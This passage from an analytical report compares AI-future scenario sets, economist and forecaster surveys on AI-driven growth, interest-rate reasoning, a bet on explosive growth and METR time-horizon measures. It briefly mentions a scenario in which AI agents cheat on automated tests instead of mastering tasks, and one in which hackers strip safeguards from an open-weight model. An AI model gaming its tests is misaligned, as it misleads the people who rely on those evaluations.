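The set leaves out some important combinations. None of the five scenarios combines very capable AI with slow adoption by firms, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow even if AI improves quickly, and the office accepts that this combination is possible. There is also no scenario in which AI surpasses experts and remains secure. The closest equivalent to Take-Off in the 2023 edition scored 4 for safety, while Take-Off scores 1. A planner who uses only these five futures might conclude that such powerful AI is bound to be out of control, but this is only an assumption of the scenario.

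### Whether business as usual is still possible

The OECD published a set of scenarios that covers only AI capability. For *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence available up to October 2025 and interviewed nine experts. They concluded that AI progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate. For each path, they chose a historical parallel and estimated the length of software task AI could handle, known as its time horizon.

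| AI progress to 2030 | What AI can do in 2030 | Software time horizon | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | About what it could do in 2025 | 4 hours | The speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Slows | Well-defined tasks, as a useful assistant | 2 days | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Continues | Many month-long professional tasks on a computer | 24 days | The power of computer chips over five decades |
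| Accelerates | Most or all cognitive work as well as people, or better | Over a month | The cost of reading DNA from 2000 to 2020 |

The time horizons are extrapolations from METR's measurements. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once from its 2025 level and then stops growing. If progress continues, the horizon keeps doubling at the current pace. If progress slows, the doublings take 30 percent longer, and if it accelerates, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

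"Plausible" here means only that the evidence can't rule a path out. When Hobbs and colleagues asked the experts what they expected, the experts' answers matched the two middle paths, though some also thought a complete halt or AI far beyond human ability was plausible.

The figure for the stalled path is already out of date. The Government Office for Science cites a METR time horizon of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared, which is three times the stalled path's figure for 2030. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level. The British set has no stalled path because its lowest capability score already includes a large improvement on 2026.

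The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, seems to contradict the OECD. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios with two endings each, states that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". But if AI progress can stall, as Hobbs and colleagues believe, business as usual might seem to be a possible future.

But in one of CFG's own scenarios, Plateau, AI stops improving much. Developers run out of good data, AI agents learn to cheat on automated tests instead of mastering the tasks, and investors lose interest. CFG and the OECD therefore agree that capability could level off. CFG's claim about society is that even today's AI would change work and culture if enough people used it. The OECD paper doesn't conflict with that, because people keep adopting existing AI in its stalled path too.

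CFG's claim is right only if business as usual means a world that AI hardly touches. If the phrase means that life keeps changing at roughly the pace of recent decades, the happier ending of Plateau fits. In that ending, tens of millions of people use AI assistants, doctors check their diagnoses with AI where the law allows it, and most people have time to adapt. By 2029 they see AI as one more useful tool. Smartphones and the internet changed daily life at least as much. The economic side of Slow Burn also fits, because the British office says the long-run effect could resemble that of computers in the 1990s.

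The darker ending of Plateau supports CFG's claim less than it seems to. In it, hackers remove the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model, and a wave of cyberattacks disrupts shops, transport companies and local governments. But this happens only after an enormous training run in 2027 unexpectedly succeeds, so the ending is weak evidence of what existing AI would do.

The similarities between the three sets aren't independent evidence either. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, the OECD paper's first two authors, also advised CFG, and the British office thanks Hobbs among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on its scenarios.

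### What planners use scenarios for

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In a stress test, officials ask how an existing plan would perform in each scenario. In backcasting, they choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They can also test a plan against a shock, such as the failure of a policy that everyone expected to work.

A stress test can expose an assumption that officials didn't know they were making. Suppose a finance ministry expects AI to raise tax revenue because it raises productivity. In Augmented Growth, revenue does rise, because wages rise and people pay tax on them. In Transformation Economy, productivity rises too, but the state loses tax on wages, spends more on unemployment benefits, and can't easily tax profits that go abroad. The ministry can see that its budget depends heavily on who earns the income,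 even if it doesn't know which future is more likely.

The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that officials can add their own policies and compare the results. This suits policy testing but makes the scenarios poor forecasts. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and ministers do nothing new. Real ministers would probably respond, for example with the taxes or shorter working weeks described in the previous section.

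When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British set of scenarios, it treated advanced AI as certain and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. These three are useful for studying the pressures advanced AI would put on hospitals. But without Slow Burn, the department can't test what happens if it reorganises hospitals around AI that turns out less capable than it hoped.

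### Vivid stories and missing probabilities

Because of how institutes choose their scenarios, the share of scenarios with a given outcome does not indicate how likely that outcome is. If one scenario in five ends with AI out of control, for example, readers may mistakenly infer a 20 percent chance of that happening.

CFG began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast. Nine questions allow 512 combinations, and ruling out a single pair of answers removes 128 of them. CFG ruled out scenarios that combined an all-out AI race between the United States and China with no automated AI research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as a national security priority without that automation. That looks doubtful now that the US government already sees AI as a race. CFG also dropped scenarios in which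 powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale harm, "not because it is unlikely" but because harmful cases matter more to policymakers. The share of bad endings therefore reflects what CFG thought officials should prepare for.

Detail can make a future seem more likely than it is. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two powers then to break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

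In the darker ending of Plateau, a training run succeeds, a rival company releases a similar model, hackers remove its safeguards, cyberattacks overwhelm small organisations, governments ban the open release of the largest models, and the European Union turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force. Each event makes the next easier to believe. But even if each had a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all six would be only about 12 percent. Readers who remember the whole story may think it much more likely.

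None of the three sets gives probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues say the evidence is too uncertain, and the British office argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty this deep. CFG considered adding likelihoods but decided that policymakers would learn more from studying each future and the decisions that lead to it. All three groups say their scenarios aren't predictions, and the British office adds that the real future will mix elements of several.

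Their answer is reasonable for complete stories, since nobody could meaningfully estimate the probability that every detail of Open Frontier will come true. It is less convincing for broad questions, such as whether AI progress will slow before 2030, because forecasters do publish probabilities for those. The institutes also judge likelihood themselves. CFG calls futures without disruption "unlikely", and the foreword to the British scenarios says it is "clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030", which is hard to reconcile with the minimal economic gains of Slow Burn.

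Governments have to consider probabilities when they decide how to spend money. Suppose a retraining programme costs £1 billion and would save £5 billion if AI causes mass unemployment, but nothing otherwise (again, invented figures). A stress test shows that the programme helps in Transformation Economy and Take-Off and is mostly wasted in Slow Burn, but to decide whether to pay for it, the minister also needs to judge how likely mass unemployment is. The programme is worth its cost if that chance is above 20 percent, so a minister who believes it is between 30 and 60 percent can go ahead without a more precise estimate.

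If she has no idea how likely mass unemployment is, she could spend £50 million preparing the programme now and launch it only if unemployment starts to rise. Suppose the late start halves the savings to £2.5 billion. After paying £1 billion for the programme itself, the government would still gain £1.5 billion, so the preparation is worthwhile if the chance of mass unemployment is above about 3 percent.

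## How likely people think each future is

The minister in the last example could act on a rough probability of mass unemployment, but the scenario institutes don't offer one. Economists and forecasters have been more willing to give estimates. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups how capable AI would be by the end of 2030 and what would happen to the US economy by 2030 and 2050.

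The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. The final sample contains 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. Karger and colleagues usually combine the industry and policy groups into one group of 52 "AI experts".

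Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 economists and AI experts invited to take the survey finished it, and two of the 69 economists came from the list of famous ones. The researchers weighted economists' answers by experience and continent to adjust for who replied. But they couldn't correct for differences they hadn't measured, such as a stronger interest in AI among people willing to spend a whole working day on the questions.

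### Three levels of AI

Respondents read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030 and gave the probability that a panel of experts would choose each as the best match.

| By the end of 2030 | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories, with human assistants, that quickly improve solar cells or fusion parts | Finishes years of research in months or even days |
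| Freelance programming | Does about half of the jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all jobs that take up to five days | Does every job at least as well as any person |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels a publisher would accept | Prize-winning novels, and the negotiation of the book contract |
| Household robots | Load dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Load them in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |
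| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

AI counts as able to do a task only if it is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than a professional's pay. The descriptions cover what AI can do, not how much people use it, so respondents could assume that laws or habits would delay its use.

Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61 percent, compared with 62 percent for AI experts, 59 percent for the public and 55 percent for superforecasters. These figures suggest that if economists expect less from AI than the people who build it do, it isn't because they think AI will be less capable.

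Some of these probabilities may already be out of date. METR's time horizon had reached 12 hours by February 2026, so AI may have matched the programming part of the slow scenario before the survey closed. But freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, and AI has improved fastest at programming.

### Growth, jobs and wealth

Without assuming anything about AI progress, the median economist expects the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year between 2025 and 2030. The typical economist sees a 10 percent chance that growth will be below 1.0 percent and the same chance that it will be above 4.0 percent. The median forecast for the late 2040s is also 2.5 percent. If AI progress is rapid, the median forecast rises to 3.3 percent for the period to 2030 and 3.5 percent for the late 2040s. The table compares the groups, with the 10th to 90th percentile range in brackets.

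| Median forecast | Growth in the late 2040s | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Labour-force participation in 2050, if rapid | Wealth of the richest tenth in 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) | 55% | 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) | 54% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) | 55% | 75% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) | 58% | 80% |

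With rapid progress, one extra percentage point of growth would make the economy 25 percent larger by 2050 than in the economists' main forecast. But no group's median forecast is close to explosive growth, even with AI that can run a company and robots that can work in any factory.

Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025, and economists expect it to be 58.3 percent in 2050 without any assumption about AI. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect 55 percent, with a range from 45.5 to 61 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study. Much of the fall comes from an ageing population, and economists expect participation to drop to 59.2 percent even if AI progress is slow. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference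 between the slow and rapid forecasts to AI, which equals about 10 million workers.

The richest tenth of households owned 71.2 percent of US wealth in 2023. Economists expect them to own 75 percent in 2050, or 80 percent if AI progresses rapidly, a share last seen in 1939.

Many economists explained their modest growth forecasts by citing slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population. The forecast dates also matter. The first forecast ends at the beginning of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of that year, so rapid progress would have had little time to affect growth. The second covers only 2045 to 2049, so an economy that grew by 15 percent a year through the 2030s and then slowed could still match a forecast of 3.5 percent for the late 2040s.

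The income forecasts suggest that economists weren't imagining a boom in which output quadruples in a decade. They expect the median household, which earned $80,610 in 2023, to earn $100,000 in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. That 24 percent rise over 27 years would be strange after such a boom, unless nearly all the gains went to the rich.

Economists and the public made similar forecasts but wanted different policies. Fifty-seven percent of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14 percent of economists, even though the public was slightly more optimistic about jobs. Economists most favoured retraining for displaced workers, which 72 percent supported.

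### What economists disagree about

Two economists can disagree about growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published forecasts from economists and AI insiders. Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Their own survey led them to the opposite view, that the disagreement is about how AI will affect the economy.

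They divided up the variance of economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and its parts add up to the total.

| Source of the spread | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% |
| Differences between economists about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which level of AI will arrive | 4.9% |
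| Differences between economists that come from the level of AI | 0.3% |

The level of AI therefore accounts for only about 5 percent of the total spread. Most of the spread reflects each economist's own uncertainty rather than disagreement among economists. If we count only disagreement, the level of AI contributes even less, at 0.3 points compared with 16.1 for the effects of a given level.

A quarter of economists gave rapid AI progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If an economist at 6.7 percent and one at 20 percent both think rapid progress would raise growth by about one percentage point, their different probabilities change their overall growth forecasts by only 0.13 points. Even when all the economists assume rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts runs from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a gap of 1.6 points.

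People who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about what it will do to the economy. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), for example, Chad Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and expects rapid improvement to continue, but he forecasts only a modest effect on growth in the medium term.

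The 5 percent figure depends, though, on economists' belief that rapid progress wouldn't change growth very much. We can roughly reproduce it. With a 14 percent chance of rapid progress and an effect of one percentage point, uncertainty about the level of AI contributes

0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12

to a total variance of 2.23, or about 5 percent. If economists thought rapid progress would add ten points to growth, the same uncertainty would contribute 12 and account for about 85 percent of the total. For someone who expects that large an effect, the most important question about the economy is whether the AI will arrive.

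Karger and colleagues mention another weakness. Two people who both assumed "rapid progress" may have pictured different AI, since the description combines programming, science, creative work and robots, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be about AI instead. The researchers think this effect is small, because people who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They also excluded 11 to 21 percent of economists' answers, depending on the question, because the forecasts were inconsistent.

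### Forecasts from outside the survey

Cunningham's collection covers a much wider range of people. Its earliest entries are from 2023, when Goldman Sachs forecast 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year and the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek forecast 2.8. Moll and Imas cite the collection as evidence that predictions of double-digit growth are common among AI insiders.

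AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published forecasts range from 0.1 to 30 percent of extra growth a year over the next decade. It puts the gap in US output between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) dollars by 2035. We get about that figure by adding up the differences over all ten years; the difference in 2035 alone would be roughly a third as large.

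The published forecasts are much further apart than those in the survey. The AI experts' median of 5.3 percent, which assumes rapid progress, is about half the low end of Amodei's 10 to 15 percent. The gap is partly because a median doesn't show extreme answers, and some AI experts did forecast growth well above 10 percent. People also have more reason to publish a striking forecast than an unremarkable one, such as growth of 2.5 percent.

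Cunningham and Karger et al. can therefore both be partly right. People who forecast 30 percent and people who forecast 0.1 percent are probably imagining very different AI, or at least very different amounts of automation. Most of the economists in the survey imagined fairly similar AI but disagreed about its effects. People also disagree about the economics at the high end. An economist who expects rapid progress to add one percentage point to growth and an AI researcher who expects it to add ten would remain far apart even if they agreed exactly on what AI could do.

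Forecasts of when AI will match people also vary widely. In a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, cited by Karger and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at all tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that beats 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its expert panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. As of July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system much sooner, in October 2032.

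The definitions differ, so not all of the 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050 reflects disagreement. But the expected date matters a lot when interpreting a growth forecast. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 has little reason to expect it to speed up the economy in the late 2040s, but someone who expects it in 2032 and still forecasts little effect by then has to explain why.

A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive doesn't imply a particular rate of economic growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* notes that Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, was reluctant in *The Singularity Is Near* to turn his predictions into GDP forecasts. He expected change so rapid that it would irreversibly transform human life, which is hard to compare with an economist's forecast of 3.5 percent growth.

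### What interest rates should show

Investors also make forecasts, and they lose money when they are wrong. If they expected explosive growth soon, long-term interest rates should already be high. Someone who expects to be five times richer in 15 years has little reason to save today and good reason to borrow, so people would need a much higher return to be willing to save. Companies would also compete for those savings to build data centres and factories.

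Economists often summarise the saver's side of this with a formula:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ measures how impatient people are, and g is the growth rate of their consumption. As in Jones's model, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and nobody expects extinction. The interest rate is then 3 percent if growth is 2 percent, and 11 percent if growth is 10 percent.

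The formula also implies that fear of extinction should raise interest rates just as hope of great wealth does, because people who expect AI to kill everyone soon have no reason to save either. Low rates would therefore be evidence against both extremes.

Low interest rates would be weaker evidence against a growth boom than they seem, because bond prices depend on investors' whole range of expectations. Suppose investors think growth over the next 30 years will be either 2 percent or 10 percent a year. A bond that pays $1,000 after 30 years is worth $412 today in the first case, an interest rate of 3 percent, and $44 in the second, a rate of 11 percent. If investors see a one-in-ten chance of the faster growth, the bond is worth $375, and the interest rate is only 3.3 percent.

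| Chance of 10 percent growth for 30 years | Interest rate on a 30-year bond, after inflation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 11.0% |

*Calculated from the formula with ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1 and δ at zero.*

A calm bond market would rule out widespread confidence among investors in explosive growth, but they could still see a one-in-ten chance of it. Government deficits or central bank policy can move interest rates by a few tenths of a point, so we couldn't pick out an effect of AI that small.

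Erickson's *From Steam Engines to Superintelligence* summarises an article from The Economist and says bond yields "haven't budged" despite ChatGPT and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The summary treats DeepSeek as recent news, which suggests it was written around 2025, so it is poor evidence of what investors believe in late 2026. Readers can compare the table with the latest yield on 30-year inflation-protected bonds, which the US Treasury publishes every working day. But a moderately high yield could have several explanations.

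There are other reasons to be careful about inferring people's expectations of AI from interest rates. Pension funds, insurers and central banks hold many bonds because of their obligations or policies, whatever they think of AI. A trader who expects a boom in 2036 could bet against bonds today, but she might lose money for ten years first, and her clients might leave long before then. Rates also depend on savers' own prospects. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down even if they expect the economy as a whole to boom.

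### What share prices should show

Share prices are an even less reliable test. Faster growth would raise companies' future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today. According to Erickson, shares could soar or crash depending on which effect is stronger.

If dividends grow forever at the same rate as the economy, the price of a share is its yearly dividend divided by r − g. When γ is 1 and ρ is 1 percent, r − g is always 1 percent, so shares cost 100 times their dividends whether the economy grows by 2 percent a year or by 10. When γ is 2, faster growth lowers share prices, from 33 times dividends at 2 percent growth to 9 times at 10 percent. These multiples aren't realistic, but they show that investors could expect explosive growth without pushing up the whole stock market.

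AI companies' shares should still do better than others if investors expect AI to earn a great deal. The companies themselves clearly expect it to. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10 percent, one year's spending has to bring in about $220 billion a year before depreciation, or 0.7 percent of US GDP. Several years of such spending would have to bring in several times as much, but AI could earn that in an economy that grows by 3 or 4 percent a year, particularly since these companies sell to the whole world. The spending is therefore good evidence that they don't expect AI to fail, but much weaker evidence that anyone expects growth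 of 15 percent.

### Moll's bet on growth through 2033

In August 2026, Ben Moll arranged a bet on whether US real GDP per person will rise by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 that it will, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 that it won't, and Andrew Ho added $200,000. The total stakes are $60,000 against $240,000, or odds of 4 to 1 against such growth.

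The fast-growth side gains on average if the chance of such a year is above 20 percent, because $60,000 is a fifth of the $300,000 at stake. If everyone is betting to make money, MacAskill and his partners think the chance is higher than that, and Moll and Ho think it is lower, but the odds don't show by how much. Since Moll considers even 10 percent growth extremely unlikely, he presumably thinks he got a very good deal.

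The terms compare each year with the previous peak, so an ordinary recovery doesn't count. If GDP per person fell by 10 percent in a disaster and then rose by 16 percent, it would be only 4.4 percent above the old peak, and Moll would still win. He might also win narrowly in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, where GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the last year. If the population grew by half a percent that year, GDP per person would rise by only 14.8 percent.

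The bet described in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is high-stakes for the people involved, but it has limits as a forecast. Five people chose to take part, and one of them supplied two-thirds of the money. The bet also tests only one threshold, so Moll would lose nothing if the economy grew by 8 percent a year until 2033, even though that is far faster than most economists expect.

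Sorting people into two camps can be misleading, because the sceptic in the bet is an optimist by the standards of his profession. He and Imas treat growth of 4 to 5 percent a year as a baseline, which is higher than the median economist's forecast for an economy with rapid AI progress.

### Why the two groups remain apart

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to economists' belief that bottlenecks will limit growth. If this is right, the two groups should still disagree when they assume the same AI progress, and in the survey they did. If AI progresses rapidly, economists forecast 3.5 percent growth for the late 2040s, while AI experts forecast 5.3 percent.

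Economists who gave rapid AI progress an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher growth. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts also thought rapid progress more likely than the people in this survey did, but its economic forecasts were about the same. Better AI models alone may therefore do little to end the disagreement. Evidence about how much output rises when firms use those models would probably help more.

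Incentives are another possible cause. Predictions of an economic revolution help AI companies attract investors, customers and talented staff. Economists, however, may risk their reputations more by forecasting 20 percent growth than by repeating last year's figure. The survey offered prizes for well-explained forecasts but no reward for accurate ones, so it didn't remove either incentive.

Incentives don't seem to explain the whole gap, because high forecasts don't come only from people with something to sell. MacAskill, a philosopher, risked his own money on a forecast more extreme than most AI experts' answers. People inside the industry don't all repeat the most dramatic claims either. The AI experts' median forecast for the years to 2030, without any assumption about AI, was 2.5 percent, the same as the economists'. But because nearly half of those experts work in policy, we can't tell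 how company employees answered.

Incentives are also hard to separate from selection, because people who believe AI will transform the economy are more likely to work on it. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* describes a Stanford seminar in October 2025 where Tamay Besiroglu, who had defended the possibility of explosive growth in the Asterisk debate, spoke as chief executive of the AI company Mechanize. According to Karger and colleagues, he and Ege Erdil had earlier put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent if AI can broadly replace human labour. Besiroglu might have founded Mechanize because he believed this, and running it might now make the belief harder to give up.

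Superforecasters offer a partial check, because researchers chose them for their accuracy rather than their field. They agree with economists when they make no assumption about AI, and their forecast of 4.0 percent growth under rapid progress is closer to the economists' than to the AI experts'. This supports the view that people already enthusiastic about AI are more likely to go into the field. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known fairly soon, and nobody has a record of predicting growth 20 years ahead in an economy with superhuman AI.

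The last explanation is that respondents didn't take the scenarios literally. The rapid scenario describes AI and robots that can do most jobs better than people and for no more money. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth with much less capable AI. An economist can believe in both superhuman AI and slow growth if firms hardly use the AI, or if the remaining bottlenecks are very tight. But some respondents may have been unable to imagine such AI and adjusted a familiar growth rate upwards. Karger and colleagues suspect something similar, since the survey showed a chart of past growth next to each question.

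Answers to another question support that suspicion. If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect workers to use generative AI in 62 percent of their working hours in 2050, so slow adoption can't fully explain why they forecast so little growth. Superforecasters expect only 33 percent, yet they forecast faster growth than economists do. They may think each hour of use will be worth more than economists think, or that machines working without people will produce most of the gain. They may also have answered each question without considering the others.

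## What changed after 2024 and how earlier forecasts fared

We can now check many shorter-term forecasts against what has happened since 2024, though not yet those for 2050. AI systems have improved enormously on tests, while the US economy has performed much as it did before.

| Measure | 2024, or when the test began | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| *What AI can do* | | |
| METR's 50 percent time horizon | About 4 minutes (early 2024) | About 12 hours (February 2026), then at least 16 hours |
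| FrontierMath Tier 4, best score | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, best score | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| *The US economy* | | |
| Growth in real GDP | 2.8% (2024) | About 2% (2025) |
| Growth in labour productivity | 2–3% (2024) | 2–3% (2025) |
| Unemployment, average for the year | 4.0% (2024) | About 4.3% (2025) |

FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 are AI tests introduced after 2024. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on it. That result isn't strictly comparable with earlier scores, because Epoch has since corrected errors in the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC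 Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7 percent with standard software around the model and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own memory features.

The government won't publish full-year economic figures for 2026 until 2027, but evidence from 2026 doesn't point to a break either. Musk took 2 percent as the current growth rate in his September forecast, and Korinek and colleagues wrote that month that AI's effects on the labour market had been "relatively muted" even though people were using it much more. Young workers may be an exception. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. These workers are a small part of the labour force, so even a gap that large hardly changes the national unemployment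 rate.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it pays skilled people to do most of them against the clock. It then gives the tasks to an AI system and fits a curve that predicts how often the system succeeds on tasks of a given length. A simple version of the curve is

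Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of 16 hours therefore describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works alone. AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

Requiring a success rate higher than 50 percent makes the horizon much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the 80 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 4 hours. If we take its 50 percent horizon as 16 hours, b is 1. The formula then predicts 94 percent success on one-hour tasks but only 29 percent on tasks that take a working week. The model would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks shorter than about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring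 one accurately would require many more short tasks.

Marcus's main objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) is that people need reliable systems, and succeeding half the time is a low bar. METR's data weaken the objection a little. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks GPT-5 does reliably could use it for those and give the others to people.

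The long horizons are also very uncertain. METR warns that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with the tasks it was using, because the best systems solve nearly all of them. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours, though even the low end is 75 times the horizon of early 2024. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model and lowered its results for recent systems by up to 20 percent. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

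*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's results from a larger set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. METR's new set also includes work that requires judgement, and AI did much worse on that work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

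### Success at real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. For this reason, Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. We have had some evidence from real work since September 2026, when OpenAI began publishing how often its agents complete its researchers' own tasks.

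According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs, but only 25 percent when they wrote the code that serves models to users.

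Naam finds much slower progress in the same kind of data. He estimates that the longest real research tasks AI can complete 80 percent of the time take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and he says the gap is growing.

We can reconcile most of this by fitting a rough curve like METR's to OpenAI's four success rates. The 50 percent horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Four success rates are too few for a precise curve, and the 80 percent values require extending it to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Even so, the pattern makes sense if agents have learned to finish many long tasks they used to fail but still fail some short ones. An employer who needs dependable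 work will therefore see little of the rapid progress in the 50 percent horizon.

### Old evidence and steep trends

Acemoglu's low estimate relies mostly on evidence from 2023, when the best models had a time horizon of about four minutes. The experiments behind it couldn't measure what a company saves when AI completes a week of programming by itself, because no system could do that at the time. Even if they measured the effects of those early models well, they are a poor basis for predicting AI's effects ten years later.

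Acemoglu's GDP estimate could still turn out to be about right, even though some of its inputs are outdated. It works out at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year, and nothing in the economic data so far contradicts that. If firms remain slow to use the better systems, two errors in his inputs could cancel out.

People who extend a steep trend can just as easily make the opposite mistake. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while several estimates are near four months. The table starts from a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and counts 2,000 working hours as a year.

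| Doubling time | February 2029 | February 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11 working weeks | 7.5 working years |
| 4 months | 3 working years | Almost 1,600 working years |

Both rates fit part of the record, but their projections for 2032 differ by a factor of about 200. It's also hard to say what a single 1,600-year programming task would be. The measure would be meaningless by then, whether or not AI had kept improving.

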